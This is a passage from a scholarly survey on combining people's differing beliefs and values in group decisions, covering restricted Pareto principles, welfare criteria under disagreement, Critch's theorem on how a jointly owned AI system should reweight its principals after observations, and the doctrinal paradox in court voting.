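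Nehring argues that if the two are trustees investing for a child, even someone who accepts both defences can overrule them. The trustees have no legitimate stake of their own, so their opinions matter only as information about what would be best for the child. This distinction seems right, and it limits where Mongin's argument applies. Two friends choosing a holiday can reasonably ask others to respect their choice whatever their reasons. A council deciding on a flood barrier for a town is closer to the trustees, so its members' agreement deserves more scrutiny.

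Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. A people may be entitled to carry out what it has unanimously decided, and he doubts that conflicting reasons would undermine this right. His argument is about whether the unanimous preference gives an observer a reason to judge the bridge good.

A second objection is that agreement on what to do is enough, even if people's reasons differ. Nehring observes that reasons help to make a decision legitimate to people who oppose it, and nobody opposes a unanimous choice. The objection is most persuasive when the facts are not in dispute, as in a second version of Mongin's bridge, where everyone knows that the bridge will destroy L's traditional way of life and make its poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the loss of the traditional way of life but regret the greater comfort of the poor, because they expect better-off poor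 people to demand more political influence. The sentimentalists feel the opposite way about both effects. Both groups favor the bridge because each thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets.

Mongin says that the observer still should not endorse the bridge just because everyone wants it. This is harder to accept than his verdict on the original version, because no evidence could show that either group is wrong about the consequences. Two people who swap an apple for a banana also have opposite reasons, and nobody thinks their agreement is spurious. The two-stage method favors building the bridge, because everyone's net utility from it is positive and so the total is too. Adding utilities is an arbitration rule of the kind that Mongin's third premise excludes, but a group that accepts Harsanyi's argument already has such a rule.

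The last objection is that belief and taste may not separate cleanly enough for us to tell spurious agreement from genuine agreement. Because of the identification problem, choices alone can't separate them. Suppose Mara and Jon both give their team a 0.5 chance of winning. Mara would value the mountains at 1.4 after a win and 0.6 otherwise, and Jon would value the seaside at 0.6 after a win and 1.4 otherwise. They would make all the same choices between acts as before. But they would now agree about the match, and act a would send each of them to their favourite place when they would enjoy it most. The two-stage method would also rank act a higher, by 0.7 to 0.3.

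Dietrich describes two opposite reactions to this. One is to be warier of the Pareto principle, because any agreement might conceal a conflict. The other is to stop talking about beliefs and spurious agreement and return to the full Pareto principle, as Sprumont's view suggests. The second reaction is better suited to an economist who observes only choices than to a group that can question its members.

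Even when people answer honestly, the line between belief and taste depends on how finely the group describes the outcomes. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, argue that a group using the two-stage method can reverse its choice when it analyses the same situation in more detail, and may keep reversing it as it adds more, although no member's preferences change. For example, if the only outcomes listed for the duel are "a duel" and "no duel", each man values a duel at 0.10, so the group's utility for it is also 0.10 and they should fight. If the list says who wins, the duel scores −2 and they should go home.

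A related criticism, which Mongin finds powerful, is that the outcomes in any analysis are never final, because each is a gamble on what happens next. A group still has some guidance about when to stop adding detail, because more detail doesn't change the two-stage score if the members agree on how likely each continuation is, given the outcome. The description "a duel" fails this check because it leaves out the question the two men disagree about most.

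## Narrower versions of the unanimity requirement

A group that can question its members can check the reasons behind each agreement. Economists have also looked for a general test that distinguishes the duel from the fruit swap without questioning anyone. They usually narrow the Pareto principle so that a unanimous preference counts only if people's probabilities meet some further condition.

### Agreement on the odds

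In 2004 Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying the unanimity requirement only to comparisons between lotteries. They call an act a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each possible outcome. A bet on a fair coin normally qualifies, but the duel does not, because each man gives his own victory a probability of 0.85. Their condition requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

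This condition has strong consequences in Savage's framework, although it seems weak. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, the condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their credences.

The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Savage's states can be divided so finely that, for any probability, there is an event to which every member gives that probability. The members therefore agree on the probabilities in enough lotteries for the theorem to apply.

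The proof for credences starts with an event E to which everyone gives a probability of 0.5, and two outcomes, x and y, where the group prefers x to y. One act yields x if E happens and y if it does not, and another act does the reverse. Every member sees both acts as the same fifty-fifty lottery and is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group prefers x, it can be indifferent only if it also gives E a probability of 0.5.

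Suppose Mara has a credence of 0.7 in each of two events, A and B, and Jon has a credence of 0.3 in each. Could the group give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5?

| | A | Not B | C, halfway between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Jon | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Group | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

A theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that there is an event C whose probability is halfway between those of A and "not B" for Mara, Jon and the group alike. Mara and Jon each give A and B the same probability, so they both give C a probability of 0.5, and the group must do the same. But if the group gave A a probability of 0.6 and "not B" a probability of 0.5, it would have to give C 0.55. The group must therefore give A and B the same probability.

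This means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' credences in that event. The standard argument for averaging assumes this, whereas here it follows from a condition on choices. The same reasoning shows that if every member puts one event's probability halfway between those of two others, the group must too. The only formulas with this property that also give an event zero probability when every member does are weighted sums of the members' credences. The weights sum to one because everyone is certain that some state will occur.

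The theorem places no other restrictions on the weights, so it allows a dictator and even negative weights. Excluding either requires stronger conditions. Gilboa and colleagues still found the result encouraging, because a ruling party might otherwise use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities.

Event C also shows a weakness in the principle. Mara and Jon agree about C only because their opposite opinions about A and B cancel out, so their agreement is as spurious as the one about the economic effects of leaving the European Union. Dietrich's weaker condition applies only when members have the same credences about everything, so it does not cover agreements of this kind and allows geometric pooling. A group that has good reason to pool geometrically, or to multiply, has to reject the 2004 principle.

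### One belief that would justify the choice

People seldom agree on the odds of anything important, so a principle limited to agreed odds does not cover most real agreements. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues propose a principle that covers more of them. Everyone affected by a choice must strictly prefer it, given their own credences. There must also be at least one set of probabilities, not necessarily held by anyone, that would lead all of them to prefer it if they shared it.

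The swap of apples and bananas passes, because it involves no uncertainty. The bet on oil fails, because it favors Ann only if the probability of a high price is above 1/2 and favors Bill only if it is below 1/2. The duel also fails, because no single probability would make both men want to fight.

People can disagree a great deal and still pass the test. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs a $1 million investment and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She is 90 percent sure of success but can't face the risk of losing her money. Barry, a venture capitalist, puts the chance of success at 30 percent. He offers to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit, so he would gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million. Barry comes out ahead on average if the probability of success is above 1/5.5, or about 18 percent, and Agnes gains at any probability above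 zero. A shared probability of 50 percent would therefore justify the deal for both, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

The principle gets its name from a result about bets. Suppose people who like money and dislike risk have incomes that are certain, and they agree to an exchange that makes those incomes uncertain without adding to the total. If they all held the same belief, each would need a higher average income to accept the risk. The exchange cannot raise everyone's average income because it does not add to the total, so no bet of this kind can pass the principle's test.

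Gilboa and colleagues also prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, the choice raises their weighted total utility in at least one state. This test uses only utilities. The duel fails it with equal weights, because the average is −2 whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato's project, in which one person gains 20 and the other loses 10, passes. If the two people have weights w and 1 − w, the weighted total is 30w − 10 in one state and 20 − 30w in the other. The first is positive when w is above 1/3 and the second when w is below 2/3, so at least one is always positive.

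An outsider can apply this test without knowing what anyone believes. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can do it quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator who asks two institutions to produce a single set of probabilities under which both gain from a proposed deal. The regulator would specify the utility functions, assigning more risk aversion to a pension fund than to a hedge fund. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such rules is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, which are in the same position as Nehring's trustees.

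### Two problems with a hypothetical belief

Two acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two people, the first certain of state 1 and the second certain of state 2. The table shows each person's utilities in the two states.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After one change | 2, −1 | −3, 2 |
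| After two changes | 4, −4 | −4, 4 |

Both people would accept the first change if they gave state 1 a probability between 1/3 and 2/5, and both would accept the second if they gave it a probability between 3/5 and 2/3. But the two changes together are a bet that the first person wants only if the probability is above 1/2 and the second only if it is below 1/2. A regulator who approved each change separately would have approved the bet. This can't happen if each person starts with an income that is the same in every state and every change only redistributes a fixed amount of money.

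The other problem is that everyone involved may reject the belief that justifies a choice. For example, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and are considering a joint investment that would replace it.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abigail's income | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bart's income | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. Their agreement passes the test because both would also gain on average if the three states were equally likely, even though both consider state 3 impossible.

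Gilboa and colleagues defend this verdict by arguing that at least one of the two men must be wrong, and that an observer who accepts this can't easily rule out that both are wrong, even about the point on which they agree. But Gilboa and colleagues concede that the test depends on which states are listed. The duel would pass if we added a state in which the men make peace on the field and go into business together, with a utility of 10 for each. If the three states were equally likely, each man's expected utility would be (1 − 5 + 10)/3 = 2. A group using this test therefore has to agree on the states beforehand and leave out the fanciful ones.

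### Everyone's belief must justify the choice for everyone

Gayer and colleagues close this loophole with a stricter principle, unanimity Pareto, which requires the choice to be good for every person under every person's credences. They illustrate it with a father whose daughter asks him about a bet. He tells her that if she is right about the odds, the other person is making a mistake and she is taking advantage of it. Under the stricter principle, people may agree only to deals they think are good for everyone involved.

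Agnes and Barry still pass, because both gain whether the probability of success is 0.3 or 0.9. Abigail and Bart fail, and so do Ada and Babbage. Their case is like that of Agnes and Barry, except that Ada has no money and would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. Suppose she considers this as bad as losing 2.5 million dollars. At her own credence of 0.9 she expects 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 million, so the work is worthwhile. At Babbage's credence of 0.3 she can expect only 1.35 million, so he is glad to invest but thinks she would be better off declining.

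The no-betting principle counts Ada and Babbage's agreement, because the deal would be justified for both if they shared her optimism. Which verdict is better depends on what the test is for. An official deciding whether to block a contract has little reason to stop Ada from acting on her own judgment. But a group that wants to cite her consent as evidence that the deal is good for her has more reason to consider her partner's belief that it is bad for her.

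Unanimity Pareto avoids the problem of successive changes. If each change is better for everyone according to everyone's credences, so is the combination. But an outsider has to know everyone's credences to apply it, and people might misstate theirs to get a deal approved.

### A verdict under every reasonable belief

The principles so far only identify agreements that should not count. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, also say when a choice that everyone wants is bad. Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90 percent sure it was natural down, and Bob was 90 percent sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner 100 dollars. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay 50 dollars to replace it.

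Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars. But Joe put Bob's expected loss at 85 dollars, and Bob thought the same about Joe. Whoever was right, the loser would pay the winner 100 dollars, and together they would be 50 dollars worse off.

Brunnermeier and colleagues treat every weighted average of the members' credences as a reasonable belief, provided it fits any overall statistics everyone accepts. By their criterion, one option is better than another if its total expected utility is higher under every reasonable belief, and worse if the total is always lower. The bet is worse than no bet under every belief from Joe's to Bob's.

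The criterion is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose Bob is 90 percent sure that the pillow is poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would be worth 100 dollars to the public. Under his belief, cutting it open has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 dollars. If Joe thinks the probability of poison is only 10 percent, the expected value under his belief is −35 dollars. The group then has to learn more about the pillow or choose another way to decide.

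The total depends on how the group weights people's utilities. A second version of the criterion avoids these weights by calling an arrangement inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Under Joe's belief, the bet transfers an average of 80 dollars from Bob to Joe, so Bob could pay him 80 dollars and save the pillow. Under Bob's belief, the better alternative is for Joe to pay Bob 80 dollars. Gilboa and colleagues object that the better alternative can change with the belief. They would call an arrangement dominated only if everyone actually prefers the same alternative to it, and neither man would agree to hand over 80 dollars.

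### Speculation and self-insurance

Brunnermeier and colleagues designed their criterion mainly for financial markets, where a planner may be sure that some traders are overconfident without knowing which ones. Suppose two traders each have 100 dollars and bet 60 on the price of a share. Each is 80 percent sure of winning and has a utility equal to the square root of their wealth. Each expects a utility of 0.8 × √160 + 0.2 × √40 = 11.4 from the bet, compared with 10 without it. But the bet only moves money from one trader to the other, and their total utility will be √160 + √40 = 19.0 whoever wins, compared with 20 if they don't bet. The bet is therefore harmful under every belief.

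Trade based on conflicting beliefs can have benefits. If one trader's business does well when the other's does badly, a contract that lets them bet on their conflicting beliefs may also reduce their risks, and the planner has to weigh this benefit against the harm from speculation. Speculators also have an incentive to collect information that helps others. Overoptimistic buyers can drive up prices and cause wasteful investment, but they can also revive a market that collapsed because buyers feared sellers were offering only their worst goods.

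The criterion can even support a rule that everyone affected opposes. Suppose ten drivers know that exactly one of them will crash, but each puts their own chance at only 1 percent. Wearing a seat belt reduces a driver's comfort by 1 unit and prevents 50 units of harm in a crash. Each driver expects a belt to prevent only 0.5 units of harm, so nobody wears one. Every reasonable belief includes exactly one crash, so if all ten wore belts, the total benefit would be 50 − 10 = 40 units under any of those beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to laws that require banks to hold capital against losses.

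This principle is more paternalistic than the others. It assumes that the planner has good evidence of distorted beliefs, such as overconfidence, and it sets aside disagreements that come only from different priors. Joe and Bob might also have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow, and the planner could ask them whether they did.

Nakada and colleagues apply a related test to voting rules. A rule passes if, under every belief the planner considers possible, at least one voter has a better than even chance of getting the result they want. If nobody does, always reversing the rule's result would suit everyone at least as well. Suppose nine people use a two-thirds rule, and the planner thinks that exactly five of them will favour each proposal, with everyone equally likely to be among the five. Every proposal fails, so each person has only a 4/9 chance of getting the result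 they want. Simple majority voting would raise this to 5/9. If the planner considers every belief possible, only weighted majority rules that never produce a tie pass.

### When people give ranges of probabilities

Many people would rather give a range than a single probability. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, imagine the European Commission consulting two governments about a climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4 degrees of warming under the policy between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 percent. Each government prefers one policy to another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in that government's range.

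Under the full Pareto principle, the Commission may use only the overlap, from 40 to 50 percent. If there were no overlap, it would have to ignore one government.

Danan and colleagues therefore consider a narrower principle that counts agreement only when all members value the possible outcomes in the same way. The Commission must then use weighted averages of probabilities that the governments accept. It can use the full range from 10 to 60 percent, a narrower range within it, or a single figure, whether or not the governments' ranges overlap. A Commission that respects agreements based on common values also respects unanimity Pareto, adapted to ranges. If each government gives a single probability and the Commission keeps the widest range allowed, it arrives at the criterion that Brunnermeier and colleagues use.

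A range often leaves two policies unranked, but the Commission still has to choose. It can give each policy a score between its lowest and highest expected utility, depending on how cautious it wants to be. A policy whose expected utility runs from 4 to 9 would score 4 with full caution and 6.5 with equal weight on the two extremes.

*No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (Gilboa and Samuelson, 2022) argues that requiring a single shared probability may be too strict for people who hold a range of probabilities and judge each plan by its worst case. It would also count trades that a shared range could justify. Mara and Jon's two plans, discussed earlier, show the difference. Judging by the worst case in the range they share, both prefer a known 40 percent chance of a prize to a plan that rewards Mara if the team wins and Jon if it does not.

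Their shared range of probabilities justifies this preference for both Mara and Jon, though no single probability could, because Mara would need the team's chance to be below 0.4 and Jon would need it above 0.6. But a group that counts this agreement gives up some total utility to spare both of them uncertainty.

### Spurious agreement with identical ranges

People who share a range can still agree spuriously. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, neither of the politicians Ann and Bob will endorse the status quo over a harmful reform, but they rely on opposite ends of their shared range.

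Kurata and Nakamura require a group to respect this kind of shared hesitation. If no member considers one option at least as good as another, the group should not either. They assume that each member has a preference between some two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. The group can then give weight to several people's values only if those people all hold the same single probability. If Ann and Bob share a range of probabilities instead, one of them alone determines the group's values.

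The solution is again to count only agreements among people who value the outcomes alike. Suppose the reform would give both politicians a utility of 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so that it breaks even if the first state has a probability of 0.7. Ann now puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The rule that Danan and colleagues propose would still allow the group to adopt Ann's highest figure, 0.8, and approve the reform, which would then have an expected utility of 10.

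Kurata and Nakamura's narrower principle prevents this. Whichever probability is picked from each person's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of those picks. Ann's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3 are one such pair, so the group's range must include a figure between 0.3 and 0.6, at which the reform does worse than the status quo. Together with the rule from Danan and colleagues, the principle also requires the group to adopt its members' range if they all have the same one, which is sensible.

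Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply their original principle to people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Each person has a set of utility functions instead of a range of credences. If all these functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the principle no longer leads to a dictatorship. For every choice of one utility function from each person, the group's set must include some weighted sum of the chosen functions. This supports their diagnosis of the earlier result, because people who know the probabilities can't reach the same conclusion by relying on different ones.

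### How the principles judge the examples

The table shows which agreements count under each principle. The last column shows how Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion ranks the agreed choice against the alternative if the weights are equal and Ann, Bill, Ada and Babbage are all risk-neutral.

| Agreement | Agreed odds | No-betting | Unanimity Pareto | Every reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
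| Swap an apple for a banana | Counts | Counts | Counts | Better |
| Bet on the price of oil | No | No | No | Equal |
| Fight the duel | No | No | No | Worse |
| Cut open the pillow | No | No | No | Worse |
| Project with a total gain of 10 | No | Counts | Counts | Better |
| Agnes and Barry's company | No | Counts | Counts | Better |
| Ada and Babbage's company | No | Counts | No | No verdict |
| Abigail and Bart's investment | No | Counts | No | Worse |
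| Nehring's two investors decline to invest | Counts | Counts | Counts | Better |

"No" in the first three columns means only that the group need not follow the agreement. A group that follows the 2004 principle can still approve Agnes and Barry's company after averaging their credences and adding their utilities.

Nehring's investors pass all four tests because both give the investment a 9 percent chance of success, although they disagree completely about which of its two conditions is likely to hold. Alice and Bob's mistaken bet on an ordinary card also passes, since each has a credence of 0.96 in it. The tests depend only on people's final credences, so a group that uses them still has to ask its members what those credences are based on.

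## Letting each person's own beliefs count for that person

Each of the narrower Pareto principles sets aside some unanimous preferences. Ex ante aggregation adds up the expected utilities that people calculate with their own credences, and it follows every unanimous preference, including the duellists'. If everyone prefers one act to another, every term in the sum is higher for the first act, so the total is higher too.

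The drawback is that the group may have no probabilities of its own, as with Mara and Jon. In their total, a win in the cup final has a probability of 0.7 when Mara's bicycle depends on it and 0.3 when Jon's boat trip does.

### When news arrives

The formula has a surprising consequence for a group that will learn things and then act on them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied this consequence for a machine that two parties build together, such as a couple's household robot or a system that two countries share. He proved the main theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) later developed it.

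The parties choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own credences. We can plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between policies at random, so the points fill a region with no dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie on the region's upper right edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without crossing it, and the line's slope gives a pair of weights. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises the ex ante total for some weights.

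Now suppose the machine makes one observation, o, before it acts. We can group the total by observation:

W(policy) = Σₒ [Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ(o) · Eᵢ(policy | o)]

Here wᵢ is person i's weight, pᵢ(o) is the probability that person i gives to the observation, and Eᵢ(policy | o) is what person i would expect from the policy after updating on o. What the machine does after one observation affects only that observation's bracket, so it can maximise each bracket separately. Inside the bracket, person i's expected utility is multiplied by wᵢ · pᵢ(o) instead of wᵢ. Rescaling these numbers to sum to one gives the new weights:

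new wᵢ = wᵢ · pᵢ(o) / Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(o)

Suppose two people start with equal weights and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to an observation. If it occurs, multiplying each person's weight by their probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing these by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If they assign the same probabilities to a second observation and it occurs, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. If their probabilities for the second observation are reversed, the weights return to 0.5 each.

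The theorem extends this to any number of steps. The machine evaluates each person's interests using that person's own updated credences. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. If everyone has the same credences, the relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The same formula gave Ines 8/13 of the weight on beliefs after the pump inspection. Under ex ante aggregation, her values would get 8/13 of the weight too.

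Critch also derives the result by imagining that a hidden coin toss decided both whose account of the world is true and whose utilities the machine ought to serve. A machine that didn't know how the coin had landed would update its probabilities for the two outcomes by Bayes' rule, and those probabilities would be the weights in the theorem. The coin ties facts to values in a way that many philosophers would call a mistake, but nobody has to believe the coin is real. Critch speculates that something similar may happen in people who feel that observing the world can answer moral questions.

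### A bet on the colour of a cake

In the papers' main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

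If the weights start equal, the update produces this policy. A red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so giving her all of it scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. Fixed weights can't produce the same policy. A robot with fixed weights gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it in between, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break a tie, but one of the two would still expect at most 20.

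Alice and Bob have in effect bet influence over the robot, and both accept the bet in advance because each expects to win. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, each expects an average weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. Critch points out that both parties would want to change a policy that left such a bet unmade. The shift in weight does not always change the robot's decision. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, neither person's weight would rise above 2/3, so the robot would still split the cake.

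The two-stage method with equal weights always splits the cake, because giving each person half has a group utility of 20, while giving one person the whole cake has a group utility of only 15. The bet also fails the no-betting test, because Alice needs the probability of red to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it to be below 1/3.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tried out the theorem in FrozenLake, a simulated grid that a robot has to cross. One party wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move fails with probability 0.2 because of the ice.

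In a world without slipping, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The first party had given those eight successes a probability of 1 and the second had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first party's weight relative to the second's had grown sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so they lost all their weight at once. Under a geometric pool, someone who is certain that an event won't happen can force the group's probability of it to zero, but here they lose all their influence if the event occurs.

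Critch and Russell also examined how the losing party would see its prospects, running 100 simulations from each point on the robot's path. In the world without slipping, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. One small grid with two extreme beliefs can do little more than illustrate the theorem, but it shows when a losing party would be tempted to withdraw. Critch and Russell accept that the policy helps negotiations only if both sides will still honour the contract after losing a bet.

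### Why people might sign

Critch defends these policies on practical grounds. Each party has a fallback, such as building its own machine, and will cooperate only if the shared policy looks better to it. Suppose Alice and Bob could each expect 24 by acting alone. They would reject a robot that always split the cake, but both would accept the bet. Critch mainly worries that countries that can't agree on a shared system will race to build rival military ones, with less time to make them safe.

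Nobody has to adopt another person's credences or an average that no member believes. Anna can sign while still convinced that Ben is wrong about the river. The method also avoids the identification problem, because it uses only the products of credence and utility. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the 2018 paper, objected that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. In principle they need only rank whole policies, but this is hardly easier when the policies are for a machine that will run for years.

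The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too, so the parties still have to bargain. The same reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair plan to an unfair Pareto-optimal one.

### Losing a say over values

The most serious objection is that people who forecast badly lose influence over questions that have nothing to do with forecasting. Suppose Anna and Ben's committee postpones its decision on the barrier and adopts ex ante aggregation with equal weights. Anna gave a flood a probability of 0.1 and Ben gave it 0.6, so if the river floods, Anna's weight falls to 1/7 and Ben's rises to 6/7.

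The town then repairs the damage, and both now put the chance of another flood at 0.5. Building the barrier is worth 0.98 to Anna and 0.38 to Ben, and not building is worth 0.50 to each. With equal weights, building would win by 0.68 to 0.50. With the new weights, not building wins by 0.50 to 0.47. The correct prediction gave more weight to Ben, who also badly wants to keep the riverfront, so the town doesn't build the barrier. Although Ben's forecast was good evidence about the river, it was no evidence that his values deserve six times as much weight as Anna's.

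Small errors have the same effect if there are enough observations. Suppose an event happens half the time, and one person gives it a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.55. For every two observations, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, the second person's weight relative to the first's is multiplied by (0.55 × 0.45)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.99. If they start with equal weights, the second person typically has a weight of 0.38 after 100 observations and less than 0.01 after 1,000.

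Economists have studied a similar process in markets. Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) quotes Paul Cootner's 1964 argument that better forecasters accumulate wealth and so have a growing influence on prices. Their earlier paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), proves that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run and who ends up with nothing.

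Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, simulated two traders betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The first trader believed the probability was 0.5, and the second believed it was 0.55. Over 100 periods, the second trader's share of consumption fell from 0.493 to 0.432 on average. Compared with a market in which both had correct beliefs, his loss was equivalent to a permanent 6.45 percent cut in consumption. He would attribute this to bad luck and still expect to end up with nearly all the consumption.

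Blume and colleagues conclude that Pareto optimality by people's own beliefs is the wrong standard when those beliefs differ. They prove that, in their model, an allocation that meets this standard and leaves both people with something is not Pareto-optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. In the cake example, suppose Alice is right that the cake is red with a probability of 0.9. The bet then gives her 27 on average and Bob 3. Both would do better with a robot that ignored the colour, split the cake with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise gave it all to Alice, which would give them 28 and 4 on average.

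An outsider who doesn't know the truth may be unable to find the better plan. In another of their examples, two people with logarithmic utility have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in a state. They bet so that whoever gave the actual state the higher credence gets 60 percent of the goods. An equal division is better for both only if the state's true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Unanimous signatures do not fully answer the objection, because they may reflect what Kurata and Nakamura call a superficial consensus. Blume and colleagues imagine a population divided into many equal groups. A proposal benefits a different group in each state, and each group is sure that the state in which it gains will occur. Everyone supports the proposal, although everyone also knows that it will harm all the groups but one.

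Consent also covers only the people who gave it. A shared machine could outlast its founders, and if one country's founders forecast badly, their grandchildren would inherit a smaller weight without having made any forecasts or agreed to anything. The grandchildren would be in the same position as the child in Nehring's example of the two trustees.

### False reports

Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he has not solved. Another NeurIPS reviewer thought the rule would discourage cheating, because people benefit from reporting beliefs that predict the observations well. But a person can still gain by lying, even when the lie reduces their weight on average.

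Suppose Alice and Bob both think the cake has a 0.9 probability of being red. If both report this, their weights stay equal and each gets half the cake, worth 20. Now suppose Alice reports 0.5 instead. After a red cake her weight is 0.5/1.4 = 0.36, still above the 1/3 she needs to get half. After a green cake it is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and she gets the whole cake, worth 30. She therefore expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, although her average weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.40. Bob can expect only 18. A party might also exaggerate its fallback to get a larger starting weight.

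### Critch's later view

In a 2020 interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Critch said he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation. He called it "simultaneously a negative result", because people who aim only for a deal that looks good beforehand may get one that exploits their mistakes. He sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

He used the interview itself as an example. If he had agreed to record it with software that, unknown to him, mishandled private data, he would have lost a bet, and he would have cooperated only because of his false belief about the software. A shared machine would settle a bet like this at every step for as long as it ran. He thought his paper was most likely to do harm if someone simply ran the formula, because everyone would be excited to sign up and some of them would be badly hurt later.

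Filan suggested that stock markets also reward people who know more, and that they are stable and most people seem to accept them. Critch, who used to work in finance, would not abolish the stock market, but he cited Occupy Wall Street as a revolt against it. He also worried that a similar process in AI could permanently exclude large numbers of people and their values.

Critch had no formula for the right balance. One possibility is to limit how much anyone can lose, as Blume and colleagues propose for markets. A borrowing limit caps a trader's losses, whereas a transaction tax only slows them. A group could likewise set a minimum weight for each member, but this would make the deal less attractive. If neither Alice's nor Bob's weight could fall below 0.4, the robot would always split the cake. Each would then expect 20 instead of 27, and with fallbacks worth 24 they would not build the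 robot.

Critch hopes that people will share more information before they sign. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's credences and don't want to revise them. He doubts that people often reach that point, because in his experience a longer conversation always uncovers a misunderstanding or a fact that only one side knew. In 2017 he suggested that one party might accept a smaller weight in return for the other's information. If Alice and Bob compared what they knew about the baker and reached the same credence, their weights would stay equal and they would no longer both want the bet.

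## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

In many groups, members vote yes or no and never state probabilities or utilities. These groups choose whether to combine beliefs and values separately or to combine overall preferences by choosing which questions to vote on. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) studied this choice in appeal courts in *The One and the Many*. In the best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

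| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. The defendant wins by two to one if they vote on the conclusion, but loses if they vote on the two premises and then apply the law to the results. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, though only Judge C finds both.

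Kornhauser and Sager call this conflict between the two methods the doctrinal paradox. Philip Pettit later generalised it as the discursive dilemma, and Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*. In the doctrinal paradox, two procedures give different verdicts, and the conflict depends on a legal doctrine that determines which issues decide the case. The discursive dilemma arises when a group decides every question by majority vote and the answers contradict each other. A court that announced all three majority views would say that the defendant breached a valid contract and is not liable for the breach.

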